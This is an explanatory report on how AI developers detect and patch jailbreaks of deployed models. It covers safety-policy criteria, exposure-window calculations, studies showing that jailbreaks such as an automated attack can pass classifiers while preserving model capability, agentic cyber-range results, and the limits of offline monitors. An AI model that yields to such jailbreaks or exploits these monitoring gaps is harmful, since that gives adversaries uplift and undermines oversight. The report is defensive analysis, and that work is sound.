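# Rapid remediation of jailbreaks in deployed AI systems: patching, escalation and log retention

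## What is rapid remediation, and why do developers rely on it?

Rapid remediation means finding and fixing compromises of a deployed AI system before any adversary gains meaningful help from them. Most are jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards and produce output the developer meant to prevent. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, made rapid remediation a formal condition for releasing models that could help people build weapons of mass destruction. Other developers do similar work under other names. All of these developers expect some jailbreaks to succeed.

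A model is deployed once people outside the team that built it can use it. The best-known models are hosted, meaning they run on computers belonging to the developer or a cloud company, and users reach them through a chat website or an interface that other companies' software connects to. Users see only prompts and answers. The model's parameters, the billions of numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how it responds, stay with the host.

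### Safeguards, and how a jailbreak gets past them

Developers train models to refuse certain requests and put further safeguards around them. The web page for Anthropic's safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes a non-binding plan from October 2024 that arranges these outer safeguards in four layers. The first is access controls, with adjusted settings for vetted partners. The second is classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems that judge the prompt and the answer and can block either in real time. The classifier for answers updates its score as the text appears, so it doesn't have to wait for the full answer. The third layer is offline monitoring, in which slower and stronger detectors analyze conversations after they happen. Anthropic's example was a cheap model that scans the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a more advanced one. The fourth is a search for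 jailbreaks that got past the other layers, with a procedure for responding to them.

Suppose a bakery puts a chatbot on its website and instructs it never to reveal the bakery's secret recipes. A customer who asks for the ginger biscuit recipe gets a refusal. Another asks for a short play in which an old baker teaches an apprentice to make ginger biscuits, and the chatbot includes the ingredients in the script. The second customer has jailbroken the chatbot. The trick might reveal only that recipe, but if changing the name of the biscuit in the request reveals nearly all the others, the customer has found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most of the forbidden requests in a domain.

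Universal jailbreaks particularly worry developers because anyone who learns the technique can reuse it. A May 2025 entry in the change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the weapons threat the company had in mind, in which large numbers of people have access to a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft of the model to give them that access.

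### Why developers plan for failure

A language model accepts almost any text, in any language or notation, and developers can test only a tiny fraction of possible inputs before release. Extra layers of safeguards make it less likely, but not impossible, that one trick defeats them all. A developer could set its classifiers to block more, but this would also produce more false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. Blocking biology students and vaccine researchers makes a model much less useful. No developer has yet shown a safeguard that stops every attack. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendations on weapons misuse but offers no guarantee, because attackers keep adapting.

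Hosting a model makes this tolerable. The developer can retrain a classifier, change the instructions that accompany every prompt, suspend an account or withdraw the model altogether, without users having to install anything. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, cannot make such changes to copies already downloaded. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) notes in a footnote that once a developer releases the weights, passing red-teaming (authorised attempts to break a system's safeguards) may be difficult or impossible, since a little further training will probably remove the safeguards.

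In the same footnote, Anthropic declined to set a pass mark for red-teaming, arguing that a principled one would depend partly on how well it monitors the system and how rapidly it can respond to jailbreaks. Fast remediation can therefore make up for some weakness in red-teaming results, which is plainly attractive to a company with a product to ship. But if the company relied on fast fixes when it decided to release, a slow or partial fix undermines that decision.

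How well fast patching can make up for weaker safeguards depends on the harm, because a patch can't take back an answer that an adversary already has. If building a weapon takes months of trial and error, and the adversary needs the model's help at many steps, a patch after a few days may deny them most of that help. But even a patch within hours may come too late to stop an intruder who needs only one working piece of attack code.

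A developer that trusts neither its safeguards nor its ability to fix jailbreaks quickly can withhold the model. For example, Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

### The criterion of 2025

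Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In the 2025 versions, the company set capability thresholds and the safeguards required for each. One threshold concerned models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Before deploying such a model, Anthropic had to meet the seven criteria of its "ASL-3 Deployment Standard" (ASL stands for AI Safety Level). These covered threat modelling, layered defences, red-teaming, rapid remediation, monitoring, trusted users and deployment on other companies' platforms.

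The rapid remediation criterion required Anthropic to show that any compromises of the deployed system, including jailbreaks, would be "identified and remediated promptly enough" to prevent the system as a whole from meaningfully increasing an adversary's ability to cause catastrophe.

The test ties the deadline to the harm a jailbreak could cause rather than to a fixed number of hours or days. A week might be prompt enough for one jailbreak and an hour too slow for another. The relevant interval is the exposure window, which runs from the moment an adversary can first use a jailbreak until a working patch is live. This includes the time taken to detect the jailbreak, so a developer that overlooks one for a month and then fixes it in an hour has an exposure window of about a month. Because the test applies to the "overall system", a prompt that gets past one classifier need not count as a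 failure if another layer catches the user in time.

The measure throughout is uplift, the help a model gives an adversary beyond what other available tools would give. Anthropic used that comparison explicitly in the neighbouring criterion on red-teaming, which required it to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to "consistently" obtain greatly harmful information. That wording allows for occasional successes, which Anthropic addressed through rapid remediation.

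Anthropic gave three examples of techniques a developer could use: patching vulnerabilities rapidly, being able to escalate to law enforcement when appropriate, and retaining the logs these activities need. None was compulsory, but they complement each other. A patch changes the safeguards to block a known jailbreak, but the person who used it can still look for another one or try a competitor's model. The police can deal with that person, but neither they nor the engineers can do much without a record of what the person typed and what the model answered.

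Monitoring was a separate criterion. Anthropic had to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted range of risk, and to set up a process for reviewing its performance at reasonable intervals. The examples were watching the responses to jailbreak bounties (payments to outsiders who report a working jailbreak), analysing past traffic, and again keeping the necessary logs. Fast remediation does not guarantee that the developer estimated the risk correctly. If a developer closes every reported jailbreak within a day but receives a new universal one every week, the steady supply suggests that its original estimate was wrong, and only a review of the whole record would reveal this.

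The policy required Anthropic to write a report arguing that it met each of these criteria. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of the policy, made the final decision, and the company had to reapprove the safeguards at least once a year. If it could not make its case, it had to restrict deployment. It could also take faster interim measures, such as blocking some answers, switching to a less capable model in the affected domain or making automated monitoring more sensitive. It also committed to prepare procedures for severe jailbreaks, including cutting off access in an emergency it could not otherwise control, and to run exercises. The weakness is that the company's own executives judged whether it had acted "promptly enough", and the standard gave no figure for this.

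The "promptly enough" wording probably predates 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) took effect on 31 March of that year with revised capability thresholds, and version 2.2 followed on 14 May. According to Anthropic, version 2.2 amended only a footnote about which company insiders the security standard covers. The company's change log lists no changes to the deployment criteria in either version. According to the log, Anthropic stopped prescribing particular ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, with version 2.0, and began specifying the results they should achieve, and the "promptly enough" criterion fits that change.

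### What version 3 kept

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its whole Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the original 2023 policy had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. In explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) judged that the ASL-3 safeguards had proved feasible, but that one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for more capable models alone. It therefore separated the plans it would pursue regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry.

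Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, no longer includes rapid remediation as a criterion. Its closest equivalent is now an industry recommendation. Anthropic recommends that the developer of a model able to help novices with known chemical or biological weapons limit what the model will do, "and/or" have measures for "quickly detecting and acting on" violations of its usage policy. The developer should also make a strong case that jailbreaks cannot "reliably, sustainably" get around these measures. "Quickly" keeps the demand for speed, and "sustainably" allows for a jailbreak that works only for a while. But a developer could satisfy the "and/or" with restrictions alone, and the recommendation omits the criterion's three example techniques.

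In the column for its own plans, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections. It lists classifiers and access controls, along with red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence to continually assess the threat of jailbreaks. The bug bounties from the old monitoring criterion therefore remain as part of a company plan. Remediation remains indirectly, to the extent that the ASL-3 protections Anthropic activated in May 2025 already included it. Anthropic no longer has to show before a release that fixes will come promptly enough. Instead, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that describes its safeguards, discusses how effective they are and notes important departures from its earlier descriptions.

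Anthropic says it dropped its lists of required controls because they turned out to be too rigid. That doesn't explain very well why it dropped this criterion, which set a result and left the means open. The company also argues that it cannot guarantee a level of safety by itself while attackers adapt and competitors press ahead, which is a better explanation.

Anthropic recommends stricter safeguards for more capable systems. If AI can dramatically accelerate AI research, it recommends safeguards that even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak reliably. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic told the American securities regulator that it had met this capability threshold, based on what it expects from future models. The company's own plan for that level includes internal red-teaming that finds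 jailbreaks better than its bounty participants do. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic's page of completed goals, lists a version of that aim limited to chemical and biological weapons as achieved on 6 October 2026. The stricter standard for withstanding jailbreaks remains a recommendation.

### How other frameworks treat the same problem

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, sets a more general standard. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The *Preparedness Framework* itself describes the kinds of safeguards the company expects to need and how it will confirm that they suffice. One is usage monitoring, in which automated systems and staff should catch malicious users within an acceptable time, before the harm grows too large. This resembles Anthropic's old criterion but focuses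 more on stopping the user than on fixing the vulnerability.

OpenAI was still using its April 2025 Preparedness Framework on 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A replacement was already on the way, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI (2026) has also published a Frontier Governance Framework, which relates its practices to Californian law and the European code. When announcing it, the company said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to managing the most serious risks from advanced AI.

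In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind lists jailbreak detection and patching among the measures it may use for a model that reaches a critical level of capability, along with account moderation, user verification and bug bounties. It then assesses the measures together in a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to making their safeguards robust against adversarial pressure, including jailbreaking, and to monitoring a model after its release. The code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities, but no deadline for patching.

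None of these texts sets a maximum time for fixing a jailbreak. Anthropic's 2025 wording came closest to a usable test because it tied the speed of a fix to how much help an adversary would get. An outsider could at least ask how long a jailbreak kept working and what someone could have done with it in that time.

### From detection to evidence

Remediation involves several tasks, usually done by different people. First, the developer's monitoring may detect the jailbreak, or an outside researcher may find and report it, perhaps through a bug bounty. Researchers commonly follow coordinated disclosure, telling the developer privately and publishing only after it has had time to fix the problem. The developer then grades the report by urgency, since a universal jailbreak for weapons questions needs a faster response than a trick that makes a chatbot swear. Engineers build, test and deploy a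 patch. If a user appears to intend real harm, the developer may escalate the case beyond the team that found it, to senior staff, the police, a government body or a possible victim.

Under Anthropic's October 2024 plan, the team would start work on a patch when offline monitoring or the bounty programme revealed a jailbreak. If no patch was ready, Anthropic would adjust the model's prompting in the meantime to reinforce its safety constraints. Human reviewers would handle cases that needed judgement. The company would also retrain its classifiers on the new pattern, test them against real-world scenarios, and share threat intelligence with partners.

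Developers have to start keeping evidence before anyone knows that a jailbreak exists, although most descriptions of rapid remediation list this step last. A developer that starts saving conversations only when a jailbreak is reported cannot find out who used it in the preceding weeks or what they got from it.

### Where the comparison with software patching fails

The terms "patch", "bounty" and "disclosure" come from computer security, and much of the comparison is sound. In both fields, outsiders find many of the flaws, defenders have to decide which to fix first, and an attacker who learns of a flaw early can use it until it is fixed. A hosted model has an advantage over ordinary software because its host can change one service for everyone who uses it, whereas makers of phones and office programs can wait months for customers to install a fix.

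Jailbreaks are hard to repair because there is usually no single faulty line of code to correct. When an ordinary program leaks passwords, a programmer can often trace the leak to a specific fault, such as a missing check on the length of an input. Adding the check removes the cause, and a test can confirm that it works. A jailbreak instead exploits behaviour that the model learned from enormous quantities of text. The bakery's chatbot wrote the recipe into a play because it had learned to write plays and to include convincing detail, both of which its owner wants it to do.

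The developer can therefore teach a separate classifier to recognise the trick, or train the model further on examples of the trick followed by a refusal. Either way, it has to decide how broadly to define the trick. If the bakery blocks only plays about ginger biscuits, a customer can ask for the recipe in a song instead, but blocking all fiction set in kitchens would also turn away a drama teacher who doesn't want the recipe. A software fix can also break something that used to work, but here the problem is present from the start because attacks resemble legitimate requests. Testing is also less conclusive than it is for a software fix that corrects the cause, because the developer can only show that the patch stops the attempts it has collected and the variations it has thought of.

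Some safeguard failures are still ordinary software faults. If engineers forget to connect a classifier to one of the routes users take to the model, a programmer can find the omission and fix it permanently. Such a fault may look just like a jailbreak to the user, so the team that receives a report must determine which kind of failure it has before it can say what would count as a repair.

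## How fast does a fix have to be?

The deadline for a fix depends mainly on how long the adversary needs the model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) makes an explicit assumption about that length of time, and much of the company's confidence in rapid remediation depends on it.

### A weapons project that takes months

The May 2025 report concerns novices who try to make or use weapons of mass destruction, the threat the ASL-3 standard is meant to address. Anthropic expected such a project to take weeks or months, and expected a non-expert to need "substantial and persistent guidance" over dozens of queries. The company consulted outside specialists, including the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, but it keeps the details of its threat models internal, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

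A novice would have dozens of questions, so Anthropic concentrated on what it called "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which work across questions and leave the answers about as detailed and correct as an unguarded model's. A jailbreak that works on only half the questions, or makes some of the details wrong, helps an adversary correspondingly less.

Anthropic considered seven ways a determined person might get this help. It thought the most likely was a public jailbreak, which a novice could find by searching the web for a word like "jailbreak". The other six were discovering a private jailbreak, buying one on a black market, abusing the exemption Anthropic grants to vetted customers, stealing the model's parameters, using a copy that another thief had made available, and piecing together the help from answers to questions that looked harmless.

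Faster patching helps with only some of the seven cases. It reduces how long a public jailbreak works, and how long a private one works once the developer has heard about it. A stolen customer account requires a suspension rather than a patch, and nothing Anthropic does to its own service affects a stolen copy of the model. The argument for rapid remediation therefore depends on public jailbreaks accounting for most of the risk. That was plausible in 2025, when Anthropic pointed out that anyone could find public universal jailbreaks for most AI models.

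### One day in five to ten

Anthropic expected highly effective public universal jailbreaks to be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less", which is at most about 36 to 73 days a year.

The figure is a forecast, not a promised limit, and the company published no calculation behind it. It declined to set a numerical target for robustness because it believed nobody could yet quantify the risk of AI-assisted weapons from real-world statistics. Instead, it interpreted its own standard as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm.

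Anthropic did explain why it expected the share to be low. Intensive red-teaming had found very few such jailbreaks, and relatively few people had a reason to look for them, because the classifiers blocked a narrow range of topics and legitimate scientists could apply for an exemption. Anthropic expected to hear about public jailbreaks through its bounty programme and the threat-intelligence firms it had hired. It expected to fix most of them quickly, and said it could often adjust its classifiers in 1–10 days. It also thought each fix would make later attacks harder, because training against one type of jailbreak had given some protection against others. It expected the jailbreaks that got through to make the model's answers at least somewhat worse.

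Anthropic treated faults in its own systems similarly. If its output classifiers failed and the model answered harmful questions, Anthropic would consider this similar to, but worse than, a period with an unpatched universal jailbreak.

An average like this doesn't show how the open days are spread over the year. Seventy-three days could mean 73 separate days or one stretch of more than ten weeks. Both would fit the forecast, but the single stretch would be far more useful to a novice with a two-month project. Anyone checking the forecast would need to know how long the longest-lasting jailbreak stayed open as well as the total number of open days.

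### A worked example

The arithmetic below is an illustration with assumed inputs. In this model, new public universal jailbreaks appear randomly and independently, at an average rate of r per day, and each stays usable for T days before a working patch goes live. At least one is usable today if at least one appeared during the last T days. The chance that none did is e^(−rT), so the chance that at least one is usable is 1 − e^(−rT).

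With one new jailbreak a month, r is 1/30 per day. The chance is about 10% if each jailbreak stays open for 3 days and about 28% if each stays open for 10. To keep the chance under 20%, T must be below about 6.7 days. To keep it under 10%, T must be below about 3.2 days.

| New jailbreaks | Open for 1 day | Open for 3 days | Open for 10 days | Longest T that stays under 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
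| One a week | 13% | 35% | 76% | 1.6 days |
| One a month | 3% | 10% | 28% | 6.7 days |
| One every three months | 1% | 3% | 11% | 20 days |

At one jailbreak a month, a developer whose fixes take between 1 and 10 days could end up above or below Anthropic's forecast. T is the whole exposure window, including the time taken to detect the jailbreak.

The rate and the window appear in the formula only as a product, so making jailbreaks half as common has the same effect as fixing them twice as fast.

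The formula also holds when T varies between jailbreaks, as long as T is the average. A single oversight can therefore raise the risk considerably. If a developer closes nine jailbreaks in a day each but misses the tenth for 60 days, the average is 6.9 days. At one arrival a month, the chance that at least one jailbreak is open rises from 3% to about 20%, although the typical fix still takes a day.

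Real jailbreaks may also arrive in clusters, for instance after a new model's release, when many people try to break it at once. Clustered openings overlap more, so the share of open days would be lower than the formula gives for the same average rate, but the open stretches would be longer. Clustering could therefore be more dangerous when a project needs sustained help.

The calculation counts only public jailbreaks, so it leaves out any technique that a small group keeps private and might use for months. Anthropic considered this unlikely, partly because bounty hunters and people who post jailbreaks online would probably find the same technique before long. That argument is weaker for an adversary with unusual skill or money, though the novices in Anthropic's threat model have neither.

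The formula also doesn't account for adversaries keeping the answers they already have or choosing when to start. With one jailbreak a month and three-day windows, a jailbreak is available only about 10% of the time, but a person who keeps watch for 90 days has about a 95% chance of catching at least one and would have eight or nine days of access on average.

Eight or nine scattered days may be enough if the adversary can write most of the questions in advance, because dozens of queries might fit into one opening. But if each question depends on the result of the last experiment, a gap of several weeks stalls the project every time something goes wrong. The number of queries in Anthropic's threat model therefore matters less than the claim that the adversary must spread them over weeks.

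### Could one short session be enough?

A non-expert might briefly use a model to draw up a plan that helped a great deal, then carry it out over several months without the model. Anthropic said it could not hold "a confident view" on how likely this was. It argued that someone with months to spend would probably benefit much more from continuing advice, so it "provisionally excluded" threats that don't involve sustained use of the model from its main analysis.

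An experiment in an appendix to the same report gives some reason for concern. Anthropic recruited 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology, and gave them up to 16 hours over two or three days to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight could use only the internet, eight had a model with no safeguards, and eight had a guarded model and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak whenever they wanted. Biosecurity specialists then graded the plans.

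The people with the unguarded model did significantly better than both of the other groups. They needed two days at most, which is shorter than the three-day window in the worked example. So a brief period of good access can improve a novice's plan, which is evidence that even a short opening can be useful to an adversary. The experiment didn't test whether anyone could have carried out their plan in a laboratory, and most of the difficulty of making a weapon may lie there.

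The people using the jailbroken model wrote plans about as good as those of the group with only the internet, even though Anthropic gave them an extra day because of technical problems. With eight people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak had badly damaged the model's answers, and warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would do the same.

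That result matters for the short-session problem because Anthropic's fallback depended on it. Even if adversaries didn't need sustained access, the company expected its safeguards to reduce the risk significantly, because its classifiers were also meant to block short requests and most jailbreaks appeared to degrade the answers, often badly. Protection would then depend less on limiting how long adversaries have access and more on the poor quality of jailbroken answers.

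In case its assumption stopped being true, Anthropic also promised to monitor how long an adversary needs access, among other things. If it learned of a change that could seriously weaken its argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days.

### Do jailbroken models answer worse?

Jailbreaks often use long or convoluted prompts that make a model perform worse, and researchers call this loss the "jailbreak tax". Anthropic based its 2025 claim on the 24-person experiment and on a public challenge in which participants tried to get past an earlier set of classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Graders counted how many of the expected technical details each answer contained. Successful jailbreaks scored about 4.8 on average across the eight questions, roughly 31% lower than a model without safeguards, which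 scored about 7.0.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much worse jailbroken answers are than the unguarded model's. Participants usually moved on as soon as an answer reached the passing score, so nobody knows how much more they could have extracted. On one of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than the unguarded model's.

A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested the claim much more thoroughly in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They collected 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bounty programme, government red-teamers in Britain and the United States, and academic papers. They applied them to five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to the much more capable Opus 4.6, which they also ran at maximum reasoning effort. The models answered multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks covering biology and other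 sciences. To imitate an adversary trying to get the most out of a jailbreak, the researchers combined each one with ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score.

They measured the tax as the share of its normal accuracy that a model lost when jailbroken. On a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, Haiku 4.5 normally got 64.6% right and averaged 39.1% when jailbroken, a loss of about 39%. Opus 4.6 at maximum effort went from 92.4% to 87.3%, a loss of under 6%. Across all five benchmarks, the average loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 at that setting scored higher on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model from the previous year, did without a jailbreak.

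The one large exception to the average was a set of multi-step problems about cloning DNA, on which Opus 4.6 at maximum effort fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. Zhu and colleagues found that performance generally fell more on tasks requiring more reasoning than on recall tasks, but they called this pattern suggestive because they had only five benchmarks.

The most worrying result is for an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which reduced the performance of Opus 4.6 at maximum effort by just 2%. In a separate test with 25 harmful biology requests, it got past Anthropic's deployed classifier 92–100% of the time, depending on which of three protected models the researchers attacked. Most of the other jailbreaks in the collection never defeated the current classifiers, and some that often defeated them lowered the model's performance by about a third. Many attacks therefore still make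 the model less capable, but an adversary with enough resources can avoid this loss.

These findings can be reconciled with the 2025 claim, because the tax shrinks as models improve and Anthropic was writing about weaker models. Sonnet 4, released in the same month as the company's safeguards report, lost about 24% on average across the same five benchmarks. Anthropic was probably right that most jailbreaks of the time noticeably reduced performance, but it would be much riskier to assume the same of its later models.

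The two studies measured different things. The 2025 graders looked for details in written answers. A multiple-choice test requires only the correct option, so a model might choose correctly but leave out details a novice would need when answering in writing. Zhu and colleagues also tested only Claude models and used harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones. They recommended that safety cases for the most capable models not rely on jailbreaks making answers worse, unless someone has tested the particular model, jailbreak and task.

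With a capable model and a good jailbreak, an adversary may get nearly as much help on a day when the jailbreak works as on a day with no safeguards. Anthropic's forecast assumed that jailbreaks would be available on a small share of days and that the model would give worse answers on those days. If the answers are nearly as good, the protection has to come entirely from keeping the exposure window short.

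### When the task takes hours

The assumption of weeks or months was about weapons, particularly the physical work of making them. Getting quick answers from a model doesn't make cells grow or chemicals react faster. But an AI agent, a model that can run programs and act on the results without waiting for a person, can carry out much of a cyberattack at the speed of the computers involved.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, measures this ability on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks built for attack exercises. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI estimated the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. By May the model was succeeding in six of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's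 *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

AISI then built Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Models had to obtain an administrator's credential for the fictional company's research systems without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

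Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and TecnoAndroid's *GPT 6.2 Astra buca una rete protetta in 5 ore* reports that the slowest of the model's twelve runs took close to 59 hours.

Each of those twelve runs would fit inside a three-day exposure window. In a window of 6.7 days, the longest that kept the share of open days under 20% in the monthly example, an attacker could complete about ten runs of median length one after another, so a repair time that looks acceptable for biology would barely slow them.

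If an adversary needs L days of unbroken access, T − L replaces T in the formula, because the jailbreak must have at least L days left when they find it. With one jailbreak a month and three-day windows, the chance of finding one on a random day with at least 15.4 hours left is about 8%, compared with 10% for someone who needs only a moment. A task that needed four unbroken days could not be finished with any single jailbreak, because each window lasts only three days. Speed protects mainly when the window is shorter than the task. For GPT-6.2 Astra on this range, the window would have had to be under about five hours to interrupt every run.

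These times are not a reliable measure of how long a real attack would take. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the runs are closer to what an attacker could do with a perfect jailbreak than with an ordinary one. Nobody was defending the network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, although they had no login credentials. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or show that a model could evade a capable security team.

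The jailbreak tax may also be larger here. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave a version of Opus 4.6 without safeguards open-ended, agentic biology tasks, and nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average. The same model lost only 8–15% on ordinary questions. But the researchers had adapted jailbreaks designed for single answers, and they thought a more sophisticated adversary might preserve more of the model's ability. This result is therefore not enough to assume that jailbreaks would reduce a model's performance in cyberattacks by 40%.

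Other features of the test make the times look too long. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*), and better tools, larger budgets or a human guiding the agent could all improve the results. Real networks are often less secure than this one. The median time also fell by almost two thirds between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so a deadline that suits one model may be too long for the next.

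Haigh advised organisations to fix vulnerabilities in their own systems within hours rather than days. He was talking about ordinary software, but a developer that relies on closing jailbreaks before they help a cyberattacker faces much the same timetable. Classifier adjustments that take one to ten days are too slow for this, so the developer has to block the attack in real time or detect it while it is under way. Detection is easier because an agent generates a lot of traffic. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. If monitoring flags such a run in its second hour, the developer can suspend the account that day and write the patch afterwards.

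## How does a developer learn that its safeguards have been bypassed?

A developer can suspend an account early in an attack only if it has noticed the account by then. Many jailbreaks give no immediate sign of trouble because they work by making a harmful conversation look harmless to the safeguards. Discovering a jailbreak can therefore take much longer than fixing it.

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it could build a new classifier in 30–40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, although deploying it sometimes took days. If an adversary uses a jailbreak for three weeks before the company learns of it, even an instant patch leaves an exposure window of 21 days. Discovering the jailbreak after one day and patching it two days later would cut the window to three days.

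Developers will likely take longest to discover private jailbreaks. When someone posts a technique on a public forum, the developer can find it as easily as an adversary can. A technique that a few people keep to themselves may show up only in the conversations where they use it. Anthropic's report gives no estimate of how long the company would take to discover one.

Outsiders report some jailbreaks to the developer, for payment or for free. To find the others, developers read past conversations, study the behaviour of whole accounts, hire firms to watch the places where people trade jailbreaks, and let government specialists attack their systems.

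### Reading conversations afterwards

If the bakery's owner spent the evening reading the day's chats, she would find the play with the biscuit recipe in it. Offline monitoring automates this review. Anthropic expected that offline detectors could outperform the real-time classifiers because they don't have to keep up with the chat. The company planned to use them to find jailbreaks that people were using and to measure how often new ones appeared. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic still listed offline monitoring among its protections against chemical and biological weapons.

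Some detectors need knowledge that an AI company doesn't have. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a classifier for nuclear misuse, and runs it on Claude traffic as part of its wider system for identifying misuse. According to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, early data suggested the classifier worked well on real conversations.

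Developers describe the steps from a flag to a confirmed jailbreak only in outline, so the following case is hypothetical. A user disguises a request for help growing a dangerous pathogen, and the real-time classifiers let both the question and the answer through. That night an offline detector flags the stored conversation because the later questions make the purpose of the earlier ones clear. A stronger model then checks the conversation against the usage policy. If it also flags the conversation, it passes the case to a human reviewer.

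The reviewer checks whether the answer contained forbidden help, since a model can produce something that sounds dangerous but is wrong or freely available in textbooks. The reviewer also looks up the account, because a vetted scientist with an exemption may have received the answer legitimately. If the user had no exemption, the safeguards failed, but the cause could be a disconnected classifier or an ordinary request that the classifier misjudged, rather than a jailbreak.

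Engineers check a suspected jailbreak by running the same prompt on a test copy of the system. If it works again, they replace the question with other forbidden ones to see whether the technique is universal. They can then search stored conversations, as far back as the records go, to find out who else used the technique and when it first appeared. This search gives the developer its first rough estimate of when the exposure began.

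A nightly scan can delay detection by most of a day, and a flagged conversation may then wait in a queue behind thousands of others. The queue's length depends mostly on how many harmless conversations the detector flags.

### Ten dangerous conversations in ten million

Suppose that users hold 10 million conversations a day with a model, and that someone gets dangerous help in 10 of them. Suppose also that an offline detector catches 99% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, which would make it a very good detector.

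Suppose a classifier screens nearly 10 million harmless conversations and 10 dangerous ones on an average day. It flags 99% of the dangerous ones, or 9.9 a day, but also 0.1% of the harmless ones, or about 10,000. Only about 1 in 1,000 flagged conversations is therefore dangerous. Reading them all at five minutes each would take 834 hours a day, which would require just over 100 people working eight-hour shifts.

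Nearly all the reviewers' work comes from false alarms, so making the detector catch the last 1% of dangerous conversations would hardly change their workload. The developer can instead put a second, stronger detector between the first one and the reviewers. If it keeps 95% of the dangerous conversations it receives and 1% of the harmless ones, about 109 conversations a day reach the reviewers, and roughly one in 12 is dangerous.

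| Who or what reviews the flags | Real cases reaching people per day | False alarms reaching people per day | Share that are real | Reading time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 9.9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,011 | 834 hours |
| A second detector that wrongly keeps 1%, then people | 9.4 | 100 | 1 in 12 | 9 hours |
| A second detector that wrongly keeps 20%, then people | 9.4 | 2,000 | 1 in 214 | 167 hours |

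The last row matters because the second detector judges the conversations that were hardest for the first to classify. If both models learned from similar examples, both may misclassify a vaccine researcher's questions. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary harmless conversations could easily flag 20% of these harder ones. The second stage also misses some dangerous conversations, so the two stages together catch 94% of them instead of 99%.

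A developer cannot measure the 99% detection rate from live traffic, because nobody reviews the conversations that the detector misses. Anthropic planned to address this by running its monitoring classifiers on the systems that its bounty participants attack. The company knows that these participants are trying to bypass its defences, so it can count how many of them the monitoring detects. This test may overestimate the detection rate if real adversaries behave differently from bounty participants, who have no reason to hide.

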